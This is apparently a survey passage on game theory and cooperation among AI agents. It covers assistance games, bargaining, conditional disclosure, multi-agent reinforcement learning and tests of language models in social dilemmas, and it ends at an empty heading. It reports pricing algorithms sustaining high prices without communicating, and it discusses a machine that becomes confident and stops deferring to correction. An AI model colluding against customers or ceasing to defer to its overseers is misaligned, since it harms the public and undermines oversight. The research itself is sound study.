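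In practice, the method can also benefit the partner. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht, 2015) reports that visitors to a science exhibition played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors against it and against other algorithms. The method was as efficient as the others and achieved significantly higher welfare and a higher winning rate.

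If the partner has a fixed type and the agent's list of possible types includes it, the agent's predictions eventually become accurate. The agent may still never learn the partner's type, because an agent that always cooperates never finds out how its partner would respond to a defection.

The main weakness is that the true type may be missing from the list. In an example adapted from Albrecht and colleagues, an agent needs to choose the same side as its partner only once to succeed. The partner alternates between left and right, starting with left. The only type on the agent's list alternates starting with right, apart from rare slips. The agent chooses the wrong side almost every time, yet remains certain of its partner's type. Its probabilities only compare the types on the list, so they don't show whether any of them is correct.

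Albrecht and colleagues therefore add a statistical test. The agent simulates what a partner of the supposed type would have done, and rejects the type if the partner's actual actions fit it much worse than the simulated ones do. The agent can then try a different list of types, or choose whatever has the best worst-case result.

But some mistakes would probably pass such a test. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, while the agent's list contains one type that defects 95% of the time and another that tosses a coin. Neither type responds to what the agent does, so the agent defects. The partner cooperates once and then copies the agent's defections. After ten copied defections, the agent, if it started with even odds, is 98% sure that its partner is the near-constant defector. Its predictions are now almost always right, but only because its own defections cause the partner's. It gets 1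 per round when it could have had 2.

*Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar updating to language models with hidden personas. A coordinating program assigns contributions to three models in a public goods game and learns from the satisfaction each model reports. The four possible personas follow Fischbacher and colleagues' classification from their experiment on conditional cooperation.

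The program keeps separate probabilities for each model. With ten models this would take 40 numbers, whereas a joint table of every combination of personas would need more than a million. Keeping the probabilities separate loses no information if the personas are independent, each model responds only according to its own persona, and the personas don't affect how the environment changes.

In the basic version, the program draws one guess about everyone's persona and plans as if it were true, so it gives no weight to learning more. If the same assignment is best under nearly every guess, the responses to it reveal nothing about the personas and the program stops learning. Shi and colleagues fix this by adding a bonus for assignments whose results would differ between personas.

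### Serving a person whose wishes are unknown

A machine that works for someone also faces an unknown type, but it can share that person's goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game for this case, now often called an assistance game. A person and a machine both receive the payoff

*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ),

where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the person's and the machine's acts, and θ describes what the person wants. Chance draws θ from a distribution that both know, but only the person sees the result. The person therefore has many possible types and the machine has one. In the cooking example in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), both get 1 if they make the dish the person wanted, and the person's strategy assigns an act to each dish they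 might want.

The machine learns what the person wants without adopting those desires. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn that the person wants coffee, without wanting any itself.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine makes office supplies for a person who values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The machine doesn't know θ and considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. We can calculate how much it would gain by asking the person what θ is.

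| What the machine learns | What it makes | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 of each | 50 |
| Which item the person prefers | 90 of that item | 67.5 |
| The exact value of θ | 90 of the preferred item, or 50 of each if θ is between 4/9 and 5/9 | 67.8 |

The machine should ask which item the person prefers if the question reduces their payoff by less than 17.5. Asking for the exact value of θ would add only about 0.3 to the expected payoff. If the machine already knew that θ was above 0.6, it would make 90 paperclips whatever the answer, so it should not ask.

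A machine can use similar reasoning to decide when to defer to a person. Suppose it is considering an act that has an 80% chance of benefiting the person by 10 units and a 20% chance of harming them by 30. Acting without permission is worth 2 units on average. If the person knows which case it is and can veto the act, waiting for approval is worth 8. The machine should still wait if the person gives the wrong answer less than about 43% of the time.

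If the machine is 99% sure that the act is good, it should defer to the person only if they err less than 3% of the time. An assistance game therefore gives the machine a reason to defer only while it is uncertain. If its prior leaves out what the person wants, it may become confident and stop deferring when it most needs correction.

The shared payoff also gives the person a reason to teach. Suppose the person makes two items while the machine watches, before it starts its own work. Someone with a θ of 0.49 slightly prefers staples, and would make two of them if nobody were watching. But if the machine saw two staples, it would make 90 more, worth 45.9. The person can make one of each, which gives up 0.02 now but leads the machine to make 50 of each, worth 50. In the equilibrium Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate, everyone with a θ between about 0.45 and 0.55 makes one of each.

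Teaching works only if the machine interprets the lesson as the person intended. A person who makes two staples could mean "make more of these" or "I have enough staples now". Either convention could work if both followed it, but if they followed different ones, a person who wanted only paperclips could end up with 90 staples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method for finding the best pair of strategies assumes someone can program both players, which is clearly infeasible when one is a person.

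The model also assumes that the machine shares the person's payoff, so it leaves out hidden motives on the machine's side. It includes only one person. If two people want different things, each may have a reason to mislead the machine about how much they care.

### Bargaining with something to hide

A buyer and a seller have that reason to mislead each other. Suppose a seller owns an object that she would part with for any price above her cost, and a buyer would pay any price below his value. Each knows only their own number. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, assume that the two numbers are independent, that each could lie anywhere in some interval, and that the intervals overlap. They prove that without an outside subsidy, no bargaining procedure has a Bayesian equilibrium that meets both of these conditions:

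- The object changes hands whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's cost.
- Nobody who knows their own number expects to lose by taking part.

The theorem covers every possible procedure, however many rounds of offers it has, because of the "revelation principle". Given an equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both people for their numbers in private, work out what each would have done in that game, and carry out the result. Neither person could gain by lying to the mediator, because they could then have gained in the original game by acting as if they had a different number, which an equilibrium rules out. So Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to examine procedures in which both people report honestly.

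If the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, trade is worthwhile half the time, with an average gain of 1/3 when it is, so perfect trading would yield 1/6 on average. A procedure can make the buyer honest by charging him the seller's cost, because his report then affects whether he buys but not what he pays. Similarly, it can make the seller honest by paying her the buyer's value. Each then receives the whole gain from trade, so together they receive twice what the trade creates, and someone else has to supply the other 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no efficient procedure can work with a smaller subsidy.

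Without a subsidy, the best feasible rule allows trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this in one of its equilibria. Both people name a price at the same time, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In that equilibrium, a seller with cost *c* asks for (2/3)*c* + 1/4, and a buyer with value *v* offers (2/3)*v* + 1/12. If the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they miss a trade that would have benefited both.

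Trade now happens with probability 9/32 and brings an average gain of 1/2, so the expected gain is 9/64. The two people lose 44% of the worthwhile trades but only about 16% of the possible gains, because the trades they miss are the least valuable.

If both were honest and split the difference, they would share the full 1/6. Both would agree to this before learning their numbers. But the agreement has the same weakness as the soldiers' binding agreement to stay, because a buyer who already knows that the object is worth 1 to him expects 0.28 from haggling and only 0.25 from mutual honesty.

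The theorem requires that the cost and the value can fall anywhere in their intervals. If the cost is either 1 or 4 and the value is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. The theorem also assumes that people lie when they gain from it. Cleverer negotiators would face the same limit, because it comes from what each could gain by lying.

### Revealing a secret on conditions

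The buyer and seller could escape the limit if they could prove their numbers, but proof can hurt the person who gives it. If a buyer proves that his value is 0.6, the seller can charge him 0.6. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this danger with two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and Country 2 accepts or fights. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is strong.

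Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war costs each side 0.1. A strong Country 2 would win 80% of the time and a weak one 30%, so their expected payoffs from fighting are 0.7 and 0.2. If Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance its opponent is strong, it does best to offer 0.2. A weak opponent accepts, but a strong one fights, although both sides would have preferred a division that gave the strong country 0.8 to war.

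A strong Country 2 could invite inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which Country 1 could then attack. If that attack would lower Country 2's payoff by another 0.3, Country 2 does better to keep the inspectors out and fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side submit a commitment that depends on the other side's commitment. Country 2's commitment can be to admit inspectors only if Country 1 has committed to offering a strong opponent 0.8 and leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, Country 1 learns nothing and faces the worst punishment Country 2 can inflict. Both sides now gain 0.1 when Country 2 is strong. In the trading example, the buyer and seller can reveal 0.6 and 0.4 and trade at 0.5.

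The general result is a folk theorem for a single encounter. With these commitments, any payoffs that the players could jointly produce are possible in equilibrium, as long as every type gets at least its reservation value. Every efficient outcome that meets this condition is therefore possible, but so are unfair ones, as in repeated games, and the players still have to agree on terms.

Computer programs could make such commitments by reading each other's code, but they could get stuck in an endless loop, each waiting for the other's decision on whether to cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program avoids the loop by cooperating unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulating the other programs to check whether they would disclose and cooperate. A shared random signal ensures that copies of the program cooperate unconditionally at the same time. This design lets a cheat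 gain a little, but if ε is 1%, the gain is at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

This assumes that agents can verify private information and prove that the code they show is the code they run. The code may also contain the secret its owner wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a sealed environment, where they could inspect each other and report only what their commitments allow. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time could meet these requirements, and present the model as an ideal.

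Even a truthful disclosure can steer someone in the discloser's interest. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious first player judges each move by its worst possible outcome. The second player truthfully commits to how she will respond to one of the moves, which rules out that move's worst outcome. The first player then chooses that move, and the second player's payoff rises from 2 to 3.

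### Learning while playing

Agents that meet repeatedly can learn about each other without disclosing anything. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, builds on a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about players who update by Bayes' rule and always give the best reply to their beliefs. Language models choose with some randomness, so Kang requires less. The agents play an infinitely repeated game and see each other's acts. The theorem has two main conditions:

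1. Each agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and those beliefs never give zero probability to something that could really happen. Game theorists call this a "grain of truth".
2. Each agent's plan *eventually* becomes close to the best reply to its own beliefs, at least in the situations that actually arise.

According to the theorem, play eventually comes, with probability 1, as close as we like to the play of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. Kang also extends the theorem to agents who have to learn their own payoffs from noisy private results.

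The grain of truth condition requires more than giving every finite sequence of moves a positive probability. Suppose an agent is certain that its partner decides whether to cooperate by tossing a fair coin every round. The agent gives any finite run of defections a positive probability, but gives an endless run zero probability. If the partner always defected, the agent would still expect cooperation half the time, however many defections it had seen.

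To meet the second condition, an agent can draw one hypothesis about the others at random from its beliefs and play the best reply to it. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, this lowers the agent's expected payoff by at most the probability that two such draws would differ. With two hypotheses at 90% and 10%, the maximum loss is 0.18, and at 99% and 1% it is about 0.02. The loss therefore approaches zero as the agent becomes sure of the right hypothesis, or of one that has the same best replies.

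Each agent learns by a fixed rule that maps what has happened to what it does next. The other agent has to predict this rule, which stays the same even as the first agent's behavior changes, so two learners need not keep adjusting to each other forever. The theorem covers the prisoner's dilemma but excludes some games in which prediction and best reply conflict, such as rock-paper-scissors.

Agents can reach equilibrium without cooperating. Suppose two agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, and each believes the other will either always defect or cooperate until someone defects. By Maor and Solan's threshold, an agent will cooperate only if it assigns a probability of at least about 11% to the other being the conditional cooperator.

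- If both start at 12%, both cooperate in the first round. Each concludes that the other is cooperative, and they get 2 per round forever.
- If both start at 10%, both defect. Each concludes that the other always defects, and they get 1 per round forever.

Both pairs satisfy the theorem. In each pair, the agents update their beliefs correctly, play a best reply to those beliefs, and predict each other perfectly from the second round on. The pairs' different starting beliefs determine which equilibrium each pair reaches, and the theorem doesn't specify what those beliefs should be.

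Agents that look only one move ahead can't reach the better result. Kang proves that, under similar conditions, if every agent predicts the others' next act and chooses the best immediate response, their play approaches an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection.

When different companies build the agents, the grain-of-truth condition is hard to check in advance because it depends on how each agent's beliefs fit the others' strategies. Kang's argument that the theorem applies to language models also relies on evidence that they learn from context in a roughly Bayesian way, which is a claim about their behavior and not part of the proof.

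Kang is mainly interested in online markets where such agents buy and sell, and where their cooperation can leave other people worse off. Kang cites research in which pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. Customers then pay more because the sellers cooperate, as in Ullmann-Margalit's antitrust example.

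## Simulations with agents trained by reinforcement learning

The agents in Kang's theorem hold explicit beliefs about one another, but an agent can also learn to play a game without such beliefs. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every situation the program can observe.

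### Cooperation as a course of conduct

A fisherman who shares a lake does not choose once between cooperating and defecting. He makes hundreds of small choices about where to go and what to catch, and only the pattern shows whether he is holding back. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore treat cooperation as a property of a whole policy, not of a single move. They call a game played over many steps a *sequential social dilemma* if it passes this test:

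1. Choose a measure of conduct, such as how often a player attacks, and two cutoffs. Policies below the lower cutoff count as cooperative and those above the higher one as defecting. Policies in between count as neither.
2. Let cooperative and defecting policies play the whole game in every pairing, and put their average long-run payoffs in a two-by-two table.
3. Let *R* be the payoff when both cooperate, *P* when both defect, *T* for a lone defector and *S* for a lone cooperator. The table must satisfy *R* > *P*, *R* > *S* and 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and also either *T* > *R* (temptation) or *P* > *S* (fear).

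The condition 2*R* > *T* + *S* means that two players do better by cooperating than by taking turns to exploit each other. The standard payoffs satisfy it, since 2*R* is 4 and *T* + *S* is 3.

Leibo and colleagues built two such games. In Gathering, two players collect apples, which grow back after a set time. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Hitting the other player earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. After training, agents fired often when apples were scarce or removals lasted a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful.

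In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one catches it, each wolf nearby receives a reward, which is larger if both are nearby. The agents hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Gathering and Wolfpack can both produce a prisoner's dilemma payoff table, but Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks, which can learn more complicated behaviour, were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The table leaves out how hard each policy is to learn. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting in a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone.

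In both of these games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience helps retaliation sustain cooperation. In Gathering, this is probably because firing at a rival brings a benefit only later, when the attacker can collect apples without competition. The agents also chose their actions using only what they could currently see, so they had little means of punishing an earlier attack.

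### Guilt and envy over shared resources

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) extended the definition of a sequential social dilemma to many players by replacing the payoff table with Schelling's two curves. They trained groups of five agents in two games where selfish behavior earns an immediate reward but causes harm later.

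- In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns nothing.
- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back in a patch that someone has stripped bare.

In both games a player can also pay 1 to fine another player 50. Selfish learners did badly in both.

Hughes and colleagues then changed what the agents were rewarded for, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had developed to explain experiments with people. If agent *i* earns *r*ᵢ in a group of *N*, its reward becomes

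*r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over the other agents. The term with α is a penalty for being behind, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy, and the term with β is a penalty for being ahead, which they liken to guilt. (The conscientious soldier's guilt was narrower, since he felt it only about deserting a comrade who stayed.) Because agents eat at different moments, both penalties compare running totals in which older rewards count for less. If β is 0.05 and an agent is 8 ahead of each of the others, it loses 0.4 on every step until the gap closes.

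Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two eventually cleared the waste regularly. Envy did not help there, because fining an agent that stays in the orchard does not make cleaning more attractive to it.

In Harvest, a single envious agent among five was enough to preserve the apples, because it fined anyone who took too many. Its envy also removed the second-order free-rider problem by giving it its own reason to punish, even though punishing reduced its reward. But the fines destroyed a large part of what the group gained. Each fine took fifty times as much reward from the target as from the punisher, compared with a ratio of three to one in a typical experiment with people. That difference probably helps explain why one enforcer was enough.

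Hughes and colleagues argue that these motives help mainly by making cooperation easier to learn. The harm from stripping a patch comes long after the apples are eaten, but the gap between rich and poor agents appears immediately. When they delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup, its benefit disappeared.

A simulation like this can show that a motive is enough to produce cooperation in a particular game with a particular learning method. It doesn't show that people who share a fishery cooperate for that reason, that the AI systems companies deploy would, or that the motive would survive among agents that lack it. Agents with the guilt motive were easy to exploit, and guilt produced cooperation only when nearly the whole group had it.

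### Judging a partner by results

The envious and guilty agents could see what everyone earned, whereas players in a game called Fishery cannot even see what the other does. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) used this game in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*. Two agents are on opposite sides of a lake, and fish start young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature one 3, so an agent cooperates by leaving the young fish for its partner.

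Peysakhovich and Lerer's agent uses the size of its own catch to judge whether its partner is cooperating. They train two policies, a selfish one and a cooperative one whose reward is the two players' combined catch. They then simulate what a cooperator earns beside another cooperator and beside a defector, and set a threshold between those two amounts. During play, the agent cooperates while its own earnings are above the threshold and otherwise acts selfishly. Ideally, they would have used Bayesian beliefs, as Harsanyi's players do, but these are often too hard to compute.

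With the standard payoffs, a cooperator averages 2 with another cooperator and 0 with a defector. Suppose the threshold is 1.5. A partner who always defects soon pulls the agent's average below 1.5. The agent then defects too, and the partner gets 1 per round. A partner can restore cooperation by letting the agent exploit it for a while, which raises the agent's average. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize".

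They prove that in the long run this agent cooperates fully with a cooperator, and that a partner who pushes its earnings below the threshold earns no more than it would from mutual defection. But a partner can defect occasionally and still keep the agent's earnings above the threshold. By defecting in one round out of five, the partner averages 2.2 per round and leaves the agent with 1.6. A higher threshold would leave less room for this, but the agent would more often mistake a run of bad luck for cheating.

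Judging by results fails when the harm is rare and large. Peysakhovich and Lerer showed this with a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2, so the best outcome is for nobody to score. In a risky version, the other player has a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing, so the average harm is the same. In games of limited length, they compared their agent with one that judges each move by its *expected* effects.

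| Version | Agent judges by | What a partner gains by cooperating instead of defecting | How much worse the agent does against a defector than another defector would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Results | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary | Expected effects | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Risky | Results | −5.7 | 12.2 |
| Risky | Expected effects | 2.5 | 3.1 |

In the risky version, a defector can score five times and still have a 59% chance of having done no visible harm, so a short game may end before the agent notices any. The agent that judges expected effects avoids this problem, but it has to see its partner's moves and predict their effects, so it is useless across the lake.

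People make the same mistake to some extent. In an experiment by Fiery Cushman and colleagues, one person divided money by choosing and rolling one of two dice, one that usually gave a fair split and one that usually gave an unfair split. Others judged that person largely by how the die landed, though the person controlled only the choice of die.

### When one generous agent is enough

Guilt helped in Cleanup only if nearly every agent had it, but in a stag hunt one generous agent may be enough. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) considers an agent that weights its own payoff and its partner's equally.

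With the earlier stag hunt payoffs, a selfish hunter needs to be at least 50% sure that his partner will hunt the stag to hunt it himself. For the generous hunter, a joint hunt is worth 3 and every other outcome is worth 1, so he does better by hunting the stag if there is any chance that his partner will too. Suppose two selfish hunters each start out 40% sure that the other will hunt the stag, and adjust this expectation to what they see. Both hunt hares, see each other do so, and never hunt the stag. If one of them is generous, he hunts the stag at once. This raises his partner's expectation past 50%, and from then on they hunt it together. The generous hunter then gets 3 per round instead of 1, so his generosity benefits him even by a selfish standard.

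Generosity doesn't guarantee this result. If the payoff for hunting alone is -4 instead of 0, a selfish hunter needs to be five-sixths sure that his partner will hunt too, and a generous one needs to be a third sure. The number of agents also matters. When each of five agents had to choose a single action for all its encounters, making one agent generous helped greatly if it was at the centre of a star-shaped network, but had little effect if every agent was connected to every other. In a game where the lowest effort by any agent determined the success of a joint project, the agents coordinated poorly even when all five were generous.

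As in Wolfpack, the outcome also depended on what agents could discover by accident. In a game where plants were worth more to both players if left to ripen, having one generous agent helped the pair learn to wait. A generous agent helped little in a game where the stag chased the nearest hunter, because that hunter usually faced the stag alone and was gored before either hunter had learned that hunting together was rewarding.

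### Rewards modelled on moral theories

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, went further and replaced the game's payoffs with rewards based on moral theories. Each pairing of agents played a prisoner's dilemma 10,000 times per run, for 100 runs. The game's payoffs were 3 each if both players cooperated, 2 each if both defected, 4 for defecting alone and 1 for cooperating alone.

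| Agent | Reward in each round | Outcome against a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of both players' payoffs | Exploited in every run |
| Duty-based | −5 for defecting on a partner who cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | Exploited in every run |
| Kind | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | Exploited in every run |
| Equality-seeking | 1 minus the gap between the payoffs, divided by their sum | Both defect |

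The first three agents cooperated with one another in every run. Some of this follows directly from the rewards, because cooperating raises the sum of the payoffs by 1 whatever the partner does, and the kind agent gets 5 for cooperating with anyone. In these cases the simulation confirms that the agents learned the behavior their designers rewarded.

The other two results are less obvious. Mutual defection is just as equal as mutual cooperation, and two equality-seeking agents ended up defecting on each other in half the runs, though with longer training such agents slowly moved towards cooperation. The duty-based agent kept cooperating with partners who always defected, even though its reward is 0 for either act once a partner has defected. Its steady cooperation probably came from the way the program breaks ties, so it should not be read as a finding about duty. The conscientious Laura,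 who kept her material payoffs and added guilt, would have defected in the same position.

The duty-based reward had a worse flaw when agents could choose their partners. Duty-based agents learned to seek out aggressive partners, who then exploited them. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, mixed nine types of agent in populations of 16, including types rewarded for doing harm. Each agent could see the others' last moves before choosing a partner. Cooperation reached about 70% where half the agents were utilitarian or kind, but this exploitation kept it to about 60% where half were duty-based.

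The duty-based agents chose known defectors as partners because of the penalty for defecting against a cooperator. All the agents made a random choice 5% of the time, so a duty-based agent whose policy was to cooperate would still defect in about one round in forty. Each of these defections carried a penalty of 5 if the partner was a cooperator, an average of 0.125 per round, and no penalty if the partner was a known defector. A person with a sense of duty would presumably want to keep promises, not just avoid breaking them, but the reward function only penalized breaking them.

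### Simulations since 2025

Partner choice can also promote cooperation among agents that are not rewarded for it. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves this for a common learning method and two rules for choosing partners. The proof requires the agents to differ in how often they cooperate, because otherwise choosing a partner would make no difference. In the long run, the population tends to be close to either full cooperation or full defection. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil still lists large and diverse populations among the field's unsolved problems, and is studying whether reputations assigned by observers would help.

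*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) drops the assumption that agents can see each other's rewards. Its agents see only what others do and experience. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then applies the same predictor to the others, in effect estimating what it would have earned in their place. In Harsanyi's terms, it assumes that everyone else has the same payoffs as it does.

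In one game, at least half the players must each lose 1 by pulling a lever so that the rest can leave and each earn 10. With five players, the best possible total is 17. Selfish learners never pulled the lever and earned nothing. Some of the agents that guessed at others' rewards reached 17, as did agents that knew the rewards, but the same players pulled the lever every time. Giving the agents a record of who had earned more in the past spread the lever-pulling more evenly, but the total fell to about a quarter of the optimum because nothing determined whose turn it was.

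In their version of Cleanup, the most productive group consisted of agents that knew each other's rewards and had a preference for the others to do well. It harvested 1,530 apples, but two agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest got no apples. A group of inequality-averse agents that estimated each other's rewards harvested about 12% less, but its five members shared the apples and the work roughly equally. Which group a designer would choose depends on whether they care only about the total harvest or also about how it is shared.

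Mohamed and colleagues also retested the kind of agent that Hughes and colleagues had designed, with different results. In Cleanup, a strong dislike of being ahead stopped these agents from eating at all. The immediate signal that had helped in 2018 was now misleading, because an agent that had just eaten looked far ahead of a cleaner that would soon have apples too. In a harvesting game with seven players, the agents rarely harvested or fired at one another, and the group's total was −1,935.

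Adding an estimate of each agent's expected future earnings corrected the mistake about the cleaner. But when agents could see only the area around them, the estimate became unreliable, and cooperation among the inequality-averse agents collapsed. Removing the estimate partly restored cooperation. A motive that is enough to sustain cooperation in one simulation can therefore fail when the agents' field of view changes.

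Finally, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents in Cleanup. Agents that estimated others' rewards from their own could not detect this, but they still divided the returns more evenly than agents that knew the true rewards. Neither group gave those two agents more apples because they valued them more, or fewer to offset the extra benefit. In both groups, the two agents ended up with about twice the return of the others.

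## Tests of language models in social dilemmas

The agents in those simulations learned a single game from its rewards. A language model has learned from a large amount of text, probably including many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and it receives each new game as a written description. In a typical test, a program sends the model a prompt with the rules, the payoffs and the history so far. The model replies with a choice, and the program calculates the payoffs and adds them to the next prompt. The other players are often copies of the same model (self-play). Companies replace their models every few months, so each result below applies only to the models named with it.

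### Moral stories around the payoffs

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play repeated two-player prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, presented either neutrally or within one of three stories. In the contract story, two business partners have agreed to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In the privacy story, two rival AI companies can violate users' privacy or pay less than their share towards protecting it. In the pollution story, two makers of a household cleaner can save money by harming the environment.

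The stories keep the payoffs of a dilemma. In the privacy story, if 100 new users are available each month, two companies that respect privacy get 50 each. If only one violates privacy, it gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both do, they get 30 each because the scandal puts people off.

The partner either always cooperated or always defected. In half the versions, the game ended early if the model's payoff fell below a threshold. There were 32 versions in all, and each model played each one five times. The morality score is the share of rounds in which the model cooperated or, in public goods games, the average share of its money it contributed.

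| Model | Morality score, neutral version | Morality score, average of the stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% |

Every model cooperated more in the stories than in the neutral version. Every model scored lower in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and lower when it risked elimination. Most scored highest in the contract story and lowest in the privacy story. This order is odd because breaking the contract harms only the partner, while the other two offences harm outsiders. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models may have treated a business partner better than a competitor.

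The score is hard to interpret because half the partners always defected. A model that cooperated first and then copied its partner would score only a little above 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 56%, matched its partner's behaviour more closely than any other model. In the contract story, refusing to honour an agreement that the partner has already broken is what Kavka would call a defensive violation, and many people would excuse it. A rival's pollution is a much weaker excuse for polluting, but both cases count the same in the score.

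### Do reasoning models free-ride?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. In every round, each copy first chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Members of the first group could spend 1 token to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1.

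The experiments took place between January and March 2025. Each model played five times, except o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting, which played once each.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
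| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

All the reasoning models, including o3-mini, which gave the most of them, gave less than the non-reasoning models. But the two groups differ in many ways besides reasoning, and o3-mini gave more at its higher reasoning settings.

The models also enforced cooperation differently from people. In the human experiment that the game copies, players punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the opposite. A reward moves a token from one player to another, while a fine destroys four tokens, so groups that can maintain cooperation with rewards keep more of their earnings. But rewards are less likely to deter a determined free rider.

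Later results make it doubtful that reasoning itself causes free riding. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 51,906 trials of 25 models on 38 games in April 2026. Affonso tested two of the models both with and without extended reasoning. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it. Which company built a model predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning ability did.

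Other parts of training may matter more. In *Coopshift* (October 2026), Liu, Du and colleagues compared seven families of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages of training: a base model that has only learned to predict text, a model that has also learned from examples of good answers, and one that has also learned from preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven dilemmas for 200 rounds, with five runs for each of 84 sets of payoffs.

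Given the last forty rounds, base models contributed in 57–60% of decisions in the public goods game, depending on the payoffs, and third-stage models in 31–42%. In a game where contributing gives a higher payoff if enough others contribute, the third-stage models still contributed 70–85% of the time. Their training therefore seems to have reduced cooperation mainly where free riding gives a higher payoff.

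*Coopshift* also tested an effect described in *The Memory Curse* (2026), in which models cooperate less when they can see more past rounds. Extending the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered average cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 in the second-stage models and 11 in the third-stage models. Most of the change appeared before the models were trained on preferences or rewards. A longer history keeps old defections in view, although it should also help cooperation by making retaliation possible.

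### Equal shares whatever the risk

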